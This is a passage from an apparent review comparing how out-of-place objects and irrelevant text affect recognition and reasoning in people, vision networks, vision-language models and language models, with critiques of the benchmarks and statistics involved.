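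In *When Pigs Fly* (2021), Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues later tested their own network, CRTNet, on the same pictures. CRTNet processes an enlarged crop of the object and the whole picture separately, then combines the results. The more confident it is about the crop, the less it relies on the rest of the scene. The table shows how often people and CRTNet named the object correctly. Sizes are in degrees of visual angle (a little finger at arm's length covers about one degree).

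| Object size | Viewer | Original photograph | Object alone | New fitting photograph | New unfitting photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1° | People | 56.0% | 10.1% | 18.8% | 5.9% |
| | CRTNet | 50.2% | 17.4% | 43.9% | 10.6% |
| About 2° | People | 66.8% | 38.9% | 48.6% | 22.3% |
| | CRTNet | 78.4% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| About 4° | People | 78.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 38.8% |
| | CRTNet | 91.5% | 76.6% | 87.3% | 51.1% |
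| About 8° | People | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |
| | CRTNet | 92.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 66.4% |

People and CRTNet both did worse with an unfitting background than with no background. Their absolute scores are not comparable, because CRTNet chose from 55 labels while people could type any word, so the losses are more informative. Moving the largest objects from the original photograph to an unfitting one lowered people's scores by 29.7 points and CRTNet's by 26.5. Moving them to a new photograph that suited them lowered people's scores by 18.0 points and CRTNet's by 5.2. Most of the loss for people therefore came from the transplant itself, perhaps because of hard edges or wrong relative sizes, while most of CRTNet's came from the mismatch between object and background.

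At every object size, the mismatch lowered CRTNet's accuracy more than people's, by between 9 and 20 points. The 20-point gap, for the smallest objects, may be misleading because people named so few of them even in a fitting photograph that their accuracy could not fall much further.

Another of the ten experiments resembles Biederman's early work with jumbled scenes. Zhang and colleagues cut photographs into equal pieces and shuffled all of them except the piece containing the object to be named. People named the object as well as usual with four pieces, but less well with 16 or 64. A network the researchers built did significantly worse only with 64. The object was intact and in its original position, so it was something like a bystander in a scene where everything else had moved. The result fits Biederman's guess that bystanders become harder to recognize once enough of a scene is out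 of place. It doesn't show how many objects would have to be misplaced, because shuffling also destroys the layout of the room and cuts through other objects.

Bomatter and colleagues compared different kinds of violation by rendering 15,773 pictures of simulated apartments with 36 kinds of household object. They lifted an object 25 centimetres so that nothing supported it, put it somewhere unlikely (a microwave in a bathroom, for example), or enlarged it to two, three or four times its normal size. These changes correspond roughly to Biederman's relations of support, probability and size.

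Each change made both people and CRTNet less accurate, especially with small objects. Enlarging an object reduced accuracy even though larger objects are normally easier to name. Accuracy was lowest for objects that were both unsupported and in an unlikely place. When such an object was small, people named it much less often than when grey or random pixels replaced everything around it. CRTNet was less accurate than people on these pictures, but the changes affected it in much the same way.

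Across twelve conditions, the researchers found a correlation of 0.89 between people's accuracy and CRTNet's. The correlation with people was 0.73 for Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, but it was also 0.89 for a version of CRTNet that relied on the cropped object alone. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that CRTNet uses context as people do. Some of the agreement probably has simpler causes, such as small objects being hard for both people and models.

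These experiments tested only judgments about the marked object. *Scene Grammar in Human and Machine Recognition of Objects and Scenes* (Bayat, Koh and colleagues, 2018) also tested recognition of the setting, though only in machines. It used SCEGRAM, the staged indoor photographs from the eye-movement research. Networks trained to recognise objects and networks trained to recognise scenes both did worse when a scene contained a violation. The drop in scene recognition is a case of spread, and it matches what Davenport and Potter found in people. The study's twenty human participants instead decided whether a scene contained an inconsistent object, so the results do not show whether people or networks were better at recognising the setting.

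### Naming an object that does not fit

Unlike the networks in those studies, which chose from fixed lists of labels, vision-language models can describe an object in any words. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* tested six such models on photographs in which an image generator had replaced one object. For example, a large piece of ham might replace a laptop in an office. The replacements were close to the original object in real-world size and had low, medium or high relatedness to the scene, judged by how similar in meaning the words for the object and the scene are. As a control, the generator also replaced the laptop with another laptop. The researchers gave the models the object's coordinates and asked them to name it.

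Averaged over the six models, accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and for new objects of the same kind, about 50% for different objects that suited the scene, and about 40% for those that suited it moderately or badly. The largest drop, about 30 points, therefore occurred even though the new objects suited the scene. Flaws in the generated images cannot fully explain it, since the models recognized generated objects of the original kind about as well as the originals. The replacements may have been less common objects with less obvious names. The scoring was also strict, and under it "bus" would have been a wrong answer for a car. Only the further drop of about 10 points can be attributed to poor fit, and four of the six models did no worse with the least suitable objects than with moderately suitable ones.

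Better evidence that the scene reduces accuracy comes from covering the area around the object with random noise. For the objects least suited to the scene, accuracy kept rising up to the strongest noise. For most other objects, it was highest with moderate noise, so some of the scene was still useful.

Noise over the object had the opposite effect. The models could still name about half of the original objects, presumably by guessing from the scene, but almost none of the replacements, including those that suited the scene. The scene therefore seems to help a model mainly when the right answer is also the obvious guess. One of the models was also sensitive to how well objects fit the scene in a set of unedited photographs, which makes it less likely that the effect comes from image generation.

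This dataset contains most of what is needed to test whether an out-of-place object affects judgments about the objects around it. It has 1,862 original photographs, the same photographs with one object removed, and versions with that object replaced by one that fits the scene or one that doesn't. The researchers asked the models only about the ham, but asking about the other things on the desk would show whether the ham affects how the models judge them.

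### Unexpected objects, and expected ones that are absent

Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked 18 vision-language models whether an object was in a picture at all, whereas a task that asks for the name of the object in a marked region gives away that something is there. They used 1,000 unaltered COCO photographs. For half of the questions, the right answer was "yes". To write these, they gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a photograph and picked a smaller object that GPT-5 did not predict would be there. The other questions, where the right answer was "no", asked about an absent object that a second model rated as highly plausible for a similar picture, such as a ball on a baseball field.

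The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed objects and false reports. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 79.6, GPT-5 scored 78.6, and the study's two open-vocabulary detectors scored about 72. The published figures imply that GPT-5 missed about 29% of the unexpected objects and reported about 13% of the absent ones as present, while Qwen3-VL-8B missed about 25% and falsely reported about 15%.

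In a smaller test, Li and colleagues took 50 easy questions from an existing benchmark and changed only the object each one asked about. For example, "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became a question about a vehicle in the background. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions but only about 60 on the new ones, where guessing would give about 50. The researchers argue that visual difficulty cannot explain the drop because the pictures were identical, but a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or more hidden than a bat. In the main test too, the unexpected objects always came from the smaller half of those in the picture.

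Hollingworth and Henderson's objection to Biederman also applies here. A model that ignored the objects and answered "yes" to whatever suited the scene would get all the original questions right and all the new ones wrong. The scores therefore show that the models relied heavily on the scene, but not that they were worse at detecting unexpected objects. To test that, the researchers would have to compare hits and false reports separately for objects that fit the scene and objects that don't.

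The first kind of question measures recognition of the odd object. The second kind involves no anomaly, because a baseball field without a ball is an ordinary sight, but it shows how a normal setting can make a model report something that isn't there. No one has tested whether a hydrant in a kitchen would make a model more likely to report an absent bicycle, as in the Bayesian example.

### Pictures that defy common sense

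Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of oddities in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* Their benchmark, ContraSense, uses generated pictures with at least one of five kinds of violation: an object is in an unlikely place, has the wrong colour or material, is the wrong size, breaks the laws of physics, or is in a state at odds with its nature, such as a burning ice cube. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions, which cover what an object is, its colour, the number of objects, how two objects are placed, whether an object is odd, and what is odd about the picture as a whole.

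A model's score on a picture is its lowest score on the six questions, so a single mistake earns no credit for the picture. People scored 96.0% on the odd pictures. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 60.0% on them and 86.1% on a matching set of ordinary pictures. If mistakes on the six questions were independent, GPT-4.1's scores would correspond to answering about 92% of individual questions correctly for the odd pictures and 97.5% for the ordinary ones. It would then make about three times as many mistakes on the odd pictures, which is a large increase but less dramatic than the fall from 86.1% to 60.0% suggests.

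GPT-4.1 scored about 62% on pictures with misplaced objects, wrong sizes or broken laws of physics, 59% on wrong colours and materials, and 45% on objects in perverse states. Apart from perverse states, its scores were similar across the kinds of violation, while those of some weaker models varied more. DeepSeek-VL, for example, scored 42% on misplaced objects and 32% on wrong sizes.

The ordinary pictures are also an imperfect baseline, because the researchers replaced the questions about oddness with questions about what objects are for. Models could correctly answer one type of question in the ordinary set more than 95% of the time even when noise replaced the picture, so part of the gap between the two sets comes from questions that a model can answer without the picture.

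The questions about colour, number and placement could show whether an odd object affects judgments about a normal one, since in some pictures only one of the two main objects is odd. Lin and colleagues labelled which objects were odd, but taking the worst of six answers mixes mistakes about the odd object with mistakes about the normal one. The benchmark could test for this effect by scoring the questions about normal objects separately and comparing the results with those for the same objects alongside ordinary ones.

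Generated pictures can also contain flaws that nobody intended. Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025), in *CAVE*, avoided this problem by collecting 361 real photographs and screenshots from Reddit, 309 of them with something wrong. They asked eight models to describe what was wrong. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 51.2 when asked directly and 56.6 when led through several steps. When told what the anomaly was, the models could explain why it was odd 81% to 91% of the time, so they mostly had the necessary common sense. But on their own they often missed the anomaly or flagged something normal instead. *CAVE* also tests judgments about the anomaly itself, rather than the anomaly's effect on other judgments. Its results suggest that asking a model to point out anomalies would be an unreliable way to decide when to distrust its other answers.

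GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are all more than a year old, and newer models may do much better on these tests.

### When the question is about something else

In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge a word while a picture was present. In one task, the model rated how easily a word brings an image to mind, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared its ratings with people's average ratings. The question is about the word in general, so the picture should make no difference. In some trials, the word came with a picture that a search had found for it. In others, the researchers shuffled these pictures so that each word got one found for a different word, used a blank white picture, or showed no picture.

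The table gives the typical size of the models' errors on the 7-point scale, with large errors counting extra.

| Model | Hard-to-picture words: no picture | Shuffled picture | Matched picture | Easy-to-picture words: no picture | Shuffled picture | Matched picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 2.67 | 1.09 | 1.70 | 1.18 |
| InternVL3 | 1.59 | 1.36 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 1.96 | 0.82 |
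| LLaVA 1.5 | 2.03 | 2.96 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| Pixtral | 2.68 | 1.87 | 2.67 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.64 | 1.53 | 2.34 | 1.11 | 1.78 | 1.01 |

For words that are hard to picture, a matched picture increased the errors of four of the five models, and all five did worse with a matched picture than with a shuffled one. The matched pictures tended to raise ratings, as if a picture of something proved that it was easy to imagine. In a similar task about how concrete words are, Qwen2.5-VL rated "nature" 3 out of 5 with a blank picture, close to the human average of 2.92, and 5 with a real one. The most harmful pictures here plausibly fit the word, so the harm does not come from pictures being out of place.

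The result is the opposite for words that are easy to picture. A shuffled picture increased the errors of four models, while a matched one made little difference or helped. The blank picture roughly controls for the presence of any image. Pixtral made larger errors with the blank picture than with a shuffled one, so the mismatch may not have caused its errors. The other three models did clearly worse with a shuffled picture than with a blank one. This result is close to spread, because a picture that does not go with a word changes a judgment about the word.

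Jiang and colleagues had 50 people rate 500 of the words next to a blank picture or a matched one. Their ratings also rose with matched pictures, but they did not become consistently less accurate, as the models did. The people saw no shuffled pictures, but some of the matched ones had little to do with their words. Even for those pictures, many of the models' shifts were larger than people's. People therefore seem better at ignoring an irrelevant picture, though the comparison includes only small or fairly old models.

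An instruction can help a little. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-VL that the picture might be irrelevant and that it should consider only the word, its errors shrank on words that are hard to picture but changed little on words that are easy to picture. On concrete words, the model did better without the instruction. Some of the interference may therefore come from how the model understands the task, since people who present a word and a picture together usually mean them to be connected.

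In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) measured how single objects affect the description of a scene. They used an image generator to erase one object at a time from 307 photographs, and 227 people and 19 models described the edited images. The key object in each scene was the one whose removal changed the description most. The models' key object matched people's in 57% to 65% of scenes, while the key objects from two groups of people matched in 73%.

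The models' descriptions depended more than people's descriptions did on large, central and eye-catching objects, and less on the people in the scene. This is relevant to the idea that a misplaced object has to be large to make a setting hard to recognise. If models give extra weight to size, a large misplaced object may mislead them more than it misleads people. But Wen and colleagues only removed objects and did not add out-of-place ones. Their measure also does not isolate the effect on the rest of the description, because erasing an object changes the description simply by removing any mention of that object.

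### Progress on ordinary scenes

Some of these weaknesses may already be disappearing, because models have become much better at describing ordinary pictures. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames of complicated social situations. The older models often overlooked important objects, misidentified them or described objects that weren't there. The newest models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none of these errors, and their descriptions were close to the best that people wrote. The one remaining difference was that models sometimes relied on different parts of a picture than people did.

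The study contained no planted anomalies, and its method would miss most effects on judgments about other objects in a scene. The researchers told the five newest models to write a single sentence and leave out objects that did not help explain the scene. An overlooked object counted as an error only if the best human description mentioned it, so a model could miss a mug on the counter without penalty if that description left it out.

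Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used more pointed questions, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in all, more than half with pictures. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer a question and all three of its variants correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%. Across all 18 models, errors in perceiving the picture made up 73% of the wrong answers.

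If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it should get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four. It almost always got a question consistently right or consistently wrong, so asking it again would seldom expose a mistake.

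Small edits sometimes had large effects. In one set of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once, while the other three questions caused few errors. Like adding a hydrant, such an edit changes the answer without changing the task. But the edits introduced nothing out of place. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, so the results do not show how often an arbitrary change to a picture would change a model's answer.

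The consistency figures also have no human counterpart, because each person saw a question only once. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower share than the best models got right in a single try at the full set. Among the questions the researchers first drafted, people did best on those about pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while for models it was the other way round. Kelly and colleagues found that questions all four human testers had solved were no easier for the models than those one tester had missed.

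## Adding irrelevant text to test language models

A researcher can put a paragraph in front of a question without changing the question. The question is then the bystander, and the added paragraph is a distractor. In contrast, an object pasted into a photograph can hide part of another object or leave rough edges.

### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

In 2017, Jia and Liang misled question-answering systems by adding sentences designed to cause errors. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead used harmless, irrelevant sentences, adding one to each of 100 school arithmetic problems that models of the time could solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compared Jessica's age twenty years ago with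 that of Claire's father, which doesn't affect the answer, 24. Other added sentences were further off topic, such as one giving someone's shoe size.

Models solved every version with an added sentence for at most 18% of the problems they could solve without one. This measure is strict, because a model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 40 versions in a row right only 13% of the time. So for most of these problems, at least one added sentence led to a wrong answer, but a typical one may not have. When the models tried each problem 20 times, they still got 99.7% of the problems right at least once. They did better when the prompt told them to feel free to ignore irrelevant information.

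Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added clauses to math word problems that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, and language models' accuracy fell by as much as 65%. Giving the models worked examples with similar irrelevant clauses did not prevent the drop. The researchers concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The drop alone is weak evidence for that, because irrelevant information also makes schoolchildren less accurate.

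They also suggest a simpler cause, which is that the training problems probably contained only the information needed to solve them. A solver used to such problems has good reason to use every number, just as a viewer used to ordinary photographs has good reason to take a hydrant as evidence of a street.

A language model's answers can also change when no irrelevant text is added. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of a 100-question test that differed only in names and numbers, and the model Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best version than on its worst. A difference between one answer without added text and one answer with it is therefore poor evidence that the text had an effect.

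Later models handled irrelevant text better, but some were still affected by it. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built artificial problems in which they controlled the irrelevant parts exactly. These parts affected both the steps that models chose and the arithmetic within those steps. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

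Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *BanglaMATH*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 solved at least 80% of a set of school problems in Bangla but were easily misled when irrelevant information was added. The researchers asked for answers without working, and both models scored at least 6.5 points higher in English, so this test was harder than the earlier ones.

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, surrounded an arithmetic problem with other complete problems and told the model which one to answer. Five small open models averaged 89.3% accuracy on the problem alone, 87.8% with nine others around it and 75.3% with 49. The drop varied widely between models. With 49 extra problems, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points and Llama 3.1 8B lost 30.5.

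### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Average accuracy can hide flips in individual answers, which Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, set out to measure. To make sure that the added text carried no information, they built it from random strings of three to eight letters, such as "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa". Each passage was 10,000 tokens long, or about 21,000 characters. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes.)

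The researchers made ten passages and placed each one before questions from four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on a range of academic subjects, and GPQA has multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science. Humanity's Last Exam has very difficult questions from experts, and SimpleQA asks for single facts. Eight models answered each question 20 times without a passage and twice with each passage. They answered without reasoning first, or with as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

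For each question, the researchers subtracted the model's accuracy without a passage from its accuracy with one. They then summarised these changes in three ways:

- The average change is the ordinary average, in which gains and losses cancel out.
- Instability is the average size of the changes, ignoring whether they are gains or losses.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the questions that lost the most.

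Suppose the nonsense changes a model's accuracy on four questions by +40, −40, 0 and 0 points. The average change is 0, but instability is (40 + 40 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 20 points, and the loss in the worst quarter of the questions is 40 points (Zhang and colleagues used the worst tenth). Someone who looked only at average accuracy would miss both changes.

Chance alone would make both new measures positive. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, its scores on two sets of 20 tries will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if nothing has changed. These differences do not cancel out when rises and falls both count as positive, and picking the worst tenth of the questions tends to pick those whose scores fell by chance. The researchers estimated the effect of chance by repeatedly drawing two groups of answers from the tries without a passage, then subtracted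 that estimate. As a check, they used half the tries to pick the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss. This mostly gave slightly larger losses, so the correction did not exaggerate the effect.

The table gives each model's lowest and highest result across the four benchmarks, in percentage points. The last two columns include the correction for chance.

| Model | Average change | Instability | Loss in the worst tenth |
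|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 7.4 to 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0 to 5.6 | 5.4 to 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2 to 6.9 | 4.2 to 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5 to 6.6 | 15.6 to 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7 to 11.3 | 12.2 to 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 3.3 to 15.3 |
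| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1 to 13.6 | 10.6 to 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy never changed by more than 0.9 points, but it fell by about 12 points on the worst-affected tenth of the GPQA questions. Mistral Large 3 lost 53 points on its worst-affected tenth. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 8.5% more of the GPQA questions correctly after reading nonsense. Some of the drops were small because the model's accuracy was already low. GPT-4.1, for example, answered only 3.8% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly before the irrelevant text was added.

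Most questions were barely affected. The 10% of questions that gained the most and the 10% that lost the most accounted for 88% of all the change.

In one of the questions where the answer flipped, GPT-5.4 had to calculate 22 / 2 + 9. Without a passage, it first chose 19, then worked out that the answer was 20 and corrected its choice. With a passage, it again chose 19 first, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept the wrong answer.

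Adding a nonsense passage improved GPT-5.4's answer to another question, which asked how low the price of a saw could go without causing a short-term loss. The saw had $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead. Without a passage, the model added the two costs and answered $23. With a passage, it correctly left out the overhead and answered $13.

### Which answers flip

The questions that flipped largely differed from model to model. If some questions were simply easy to get wrong, the same ones should have flipped in many models. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. The 10% of questions that lost the most in each model overlapped between two models only slightly more than random selections of 10% would.

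Noisy measurements can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues checked how repeatable each model's changes were. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one half of a model's tries had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the other half. With measurements this repeatable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would have shown up as at least 0.22. Each model therefore has its own weak spots, which testing a different model would not reveal.

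Three models rated how ambiguous each question was, and answers to ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than answers to clear ones. Answers did change more when the model had been more uncertain without the passage, meaning that its answers to the same question disagreed more often. The correlation was modest (0.21), and uncertainty did not predict whether the change would be for better or worse.

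Even 10 tokens of nonsense caused flips in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4's losses in the worst tenth kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's stopped growing after 100. The affected questions also changed with length. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with one length of padding therefore doesn't reliably show which questions would flip at another.

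Reasoning before answering reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Even a low level of reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability and its losses in the worst tenth, but raising the level from medium to high did not reduce those losses further. At the highest setting, the model made almost no new calculation errors, but it still sometimes misread the question or applied the wrong rule. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers asked it to think step by step. Its loss in the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. On SimpleQA, the loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because extra steps help less when the model has recalled the wrong fact.

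A model can become less steady as it gets more accurate. The training that turned Google's Gemma 4 12B from a raw language model into an assistant raised its score on an easier benchmark from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its loss in the worst tenth also rose, from 24.5 points to 40.7. This doesn't always happen as models improve, since GPT-5.5 was steadier than GPT-5.4.

### Oddness or resemblance?

The oddness of random letters does not seem to be the main cause of the flips. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random webpages, random real words and word fragments, and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All of them caused flips. The earlier questions caused the most instability, even though they were the least surprising text to find before a question. Nonsense caused the largest losses in the worst tenth on MMLU-Pro but the smallest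 on SimpleQA.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared random text with text that resembles the question. They gave seven models problems from eleven datasets, covering areas including questions about documents, reasoning, social bias and the use of software tools. Each problem appeared alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a distractor that a language model had written to resemble the question. The researchers filtered out distractors that might help the models answer. The table shows the plain averages of the eleven published scores for the four strongest models.

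| Model | No addition | Random document | Random chat | Text resembling the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |

All four models scored lowest when the irrelevant text resembled the task, though gpt-oss-120b scored only slightly lower with it than with a random chat. Lee and colleagues report larger drops, of up to 80%, because they used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down. The 80% drop was for a small model whose score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The plain average of its scores fell by 45%.

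The harm also varied greatly between tasks. Adding text that resembled the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. Such text may contain a plausible wrong answer, which a model answering from documents could reasonably use. Some of the harm may therefore come from false evidence rather than distraction.

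Lee and colleagues also argue that random text is enough to make models give socially biased answers, but the fall they cite, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, occurred with resembling text. In their results, the score was 90.0 with a random document and 84.0 with a random chat.

Gupta and colleagues kept the number of distractors the same and varied only how closely they resembled the target. In one arithmetic problem, Julia starts with 195 scones, gives some away, gets some back and loses a few. A dissimilar distractor was about Gavin's catches in a ball game, while a similar one was about Julia's cookies, with different steps. The five models averaged 87.8% accuracy with dissimilar distractors and 79.7% with similar ones.

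In a second task, the models had to follow a chain of changes between things with invented names, such as a sediment called Wesalu that becomes Wigaha, and name the first thing in it. Similar distractors raised accuracy from 93.8% to 97.8%. The question named the last thing in the chain, which appeared in no other chain, so the models could find the right chain however similar the others looked.

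Accuracy fell most in a third task, in which the models had to work out a rule from examples, such as adding an exclamation mark in front of a code, and apply it to a new code. It dropped from 52.3% to 21.0% when the distractors were examples on the same subject that followed a different rule. Picking at random from the three possible rules named in the prompt would have scored about 33%, so the models were probably following the distractors, which were more numerous. The question may also have become ambiguous, since examples on the same subject followed different rules with no clear way to tell which one to apply.

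Text on a related subject can even improve a model's answers. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, a model completed the phrase "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a statement that the main language of Russia is Russian, the model's top answers became "Spanish" and related words. The added statement made clear what kind of answer the phrase called for, though it did not contain the answer.

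Resemblance therefore seems to matter mainly when the added text offers another possible answer. The number of Julia's cookies could answer a question about what Julia has, but another chain of sediments offers no competing answer as long as its names are different. The fact about Russian could have offered one too, but in that example it mostly clarified the question.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of oddness, as comparing the hydrant with a matched toaster does for photographs. To isolate it in text, an experiment would need to compare adding an ordinary sentence with adding an out-of-place one of the same length, with the same numbers and the same overlap with the question.

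In a test closer to a jumbled scene, Gupta and colleagues mixed all the sentences of the target problem and the distractors together in a random order. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, a much larger loss than similar distractors had caused. When they shuffled only the sentences within each problem, accuracy fell to 76.3%. This resembles the losses that Biederman found with jumbled pictures, but here the shuffling rearranged the target problem as well as its surroundings.

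### Irrelevant text and shorter reasoning

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five models that reason at length before answering. When they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of 400 mathematical olympiad problems, all five models reasoned less and solved fewer problems. GPT-5.4's failure to correct itself on 22 / 2 + 9 is a small example of the same pattern.

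| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The models did not seem to treat the Shakespeare text as part of the problem. The researchers read the reasoning of another model, Qwen3-32B, and found only brief remarks that the play was unrelated. On a set of easier problems, this model reached its first possible answer after about 12% fewer tokens than usual, but its total reasoning was about 31% shorter. Most of the reduction therefore came after that first answer, where the model would normally have checked it.

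To test whether the padding caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. Without Shakespeare, the model finished reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it did so 46% of the time, and it used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the padding must have caused the difference.

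Models can reason much less with little loss of accuracy. The largest reduction in reasoning length, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA questions that followed an unrelated exchange, yet its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. On the olympiad problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones, where checking an answer is more likely to help.

Telling a model to check its work recovers part of the loss. When the researchers added a sentence asking Gemma 4 31B to check everything again, its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still in the prompt. When they removed that text before the check, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the original 72.7%. The irrelevant text therefore made the model less likely to check its answer and made its checks less effective.

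The subject of the padding made little difference. gpt-oss-120b scored 64.0% with Shakespeare and 63.5% with mathematical lemmas and proofs, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 67.8% and 68.0%. The lemmas were on the same subject as the questions but offered no competing answer, so this fits the idea that resemblance alone does little harm.

Lee and colleagues compared different distractors and found that models reasoned for longer as the distractors became more similar to the question. This only appears to contradict the result from Rodionov and colleagues, who compared padding with no padding. Text that might be useful can give a model more to examine, while plainly useless text may make it stop sooner.

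The shortening also depends on the model and the task. On MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found that nonsense shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 20% at its highest setting. At that setting, GPT-5.5's reasoning stayed almost the same length and GPT-5.4's became 10% longer. These models used only about 500 tokens per question, so they had less reasoning to cut than on olympiad problems.

### People solving word problems

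Irrelevant information also makes arithmetic problems harder for people. In *Extraneous information and extra steps in arithmetic word problems*, Muth (1992) gave 140 eighth graders problems modelled on a US national assessment. The students were less accurate when the problems contained information they did not need or required extra steps. When they thought aloud, they revealed several misconceptions about solving word problems.

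Ignoring irrelevant information seems to take a separate skill. *Cognitive and Linguistic Predictors of Mathematical Word Problems* (2016) followed 701 second graders through a school year. Arithmetic, language and working memory predicted how well they solved word problems both with and without irrelevant information, but nonverbal reasoning predicted success only on problems with it. In *Irrelevant Information and Person Effects of Word-Problem Performance*, Wang (2016) found that the position of irrelevant information affected the performance of 140 third and fifth graders at risk of difficulties in mathematics, even after accounting for their other skills.

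Adults also sometimes use numbers they do not need. *When and why people perform mindless math* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2022) reports three studies with 3,193 people, in which numbers in a problem led people to calculate even when the answer required no mathematics. The more numerical the problem looked, the more needless calculation people did and the fewer correct answers they gave. People who learned at school that every number in a problem has a use may try to use them all, which resembles the explanation that Mirzadeh and colleagues offered for language models.

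Distractions that resemble the task can impair people's performance too. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Marsh and others in which people had to recall words by category while ignoring speech. Speech related in meaning to the words disrupted their recall more than unrelated speech did.

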